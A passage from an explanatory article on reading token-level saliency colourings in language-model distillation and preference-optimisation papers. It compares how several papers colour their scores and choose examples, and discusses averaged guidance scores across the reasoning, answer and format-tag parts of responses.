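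*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tests two remedies. One uses readers' earlier ratings to predict which words they will overestimate or underestimate, then gives the overestimated words a weaker colour and the underestimated words a stronger one. This makes the scores harder to read from the colours, because two tokens with the same score can have different shades. The other remedy replaces the colours with a bar chart.

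### What a reader needs to know

To interpret "French" in strong red, a reader first needs to know the formula behind the score. If the score is a log-ratio, −0.40 means that the word has lost a third of its probability, but if it is a change in value, −0.40 means that the expected reward has fallen. The comparison model can matter just as much. In the example with "sad", the log-ratio is 0.03 against the teacher with only the label and 1.82 against the student. The reader also needs the scale to convert a shade back into a number, and the rule for marking tokens to know whether an unmarked token has a weak score or the wrong sign.

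The reader also needs to know how the authors chose the example. A striking pattern that occurs in only 5% of responses has a 5% chance of appearing in a randomly chosen one, but someone who looks through 100 responses has a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once.

| Figure | Colours | Choice of example | Averages reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Darker for higher scores | Summaries with planted errors | Win rates of whole responses |
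| Kwon and colleagues | Three highest scores in red | One short answer | How often the total score favours the preferred response |
| Gensyn | Graded, then green and red beyond 0.1 nats | A program with a planted error and a maths answer | Students' accuracy |
| Ardywibowo and colleagues | Red and blue, with shared symmetric limits | Problem and responses picked at random | Divergence between teacher and student during training |
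| Cheng and colleagues | Red and blue with fixed limits, plus a strip | Six responses picked by hand | Size of the scores in 600 responses |

Choosing a response at random protects against picking a flattering example, but a single response may still be unusual. For JOLT, the averages support the coloured example, since the average divergence between teacher and student fell during training on maths problems. But under ordinary self-distillation, it grew on one set of problems.

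Cheng and colleagues say they chose their six responses, one correct and one incorrect from each of three datasets, after inspecting the outputs and videos. To check that the teacher's guidance concerns more than formatting, they also averaged the scores over 200 responses from each dataset, averaging within each response first so that long responses wouldn't dominate. The score in the third column determines the background colour.

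| Part of the response | Share of tokens | Average score, ignoring signs | Average divergence from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 0.2021 | 0.01973 |
| Answer | 0.97% | 0.0275 | 0.00479 |
| Format tags | 5.78% | 0.0045 | 0.00071 |

The reasoning clearly gets more guidance than the format tags, with a 95% interval of 0.0184 to 0.0196 for the difference in divergence. The average score is 0.20 nats, twice Gensyn's threshold of 0.1, so using that threshold might colour a large part of these responses.

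The six pictures, however, suggest a more specific pattern. In an incorrect response to a video with negative sentiment, the rationale makes "subdued" more probable and "light" and "playful" less probable, as it should. The averages can't confirm that this is typical, because they leave out the scores' signs and include all words in the reasoning on equal terms, even "the" and "of". Checking this would require a list of emotion words, compiled before anyone looked at the scores, and a count of how often the rationale makes words that fit the correct label more probable and those that don't less probable.
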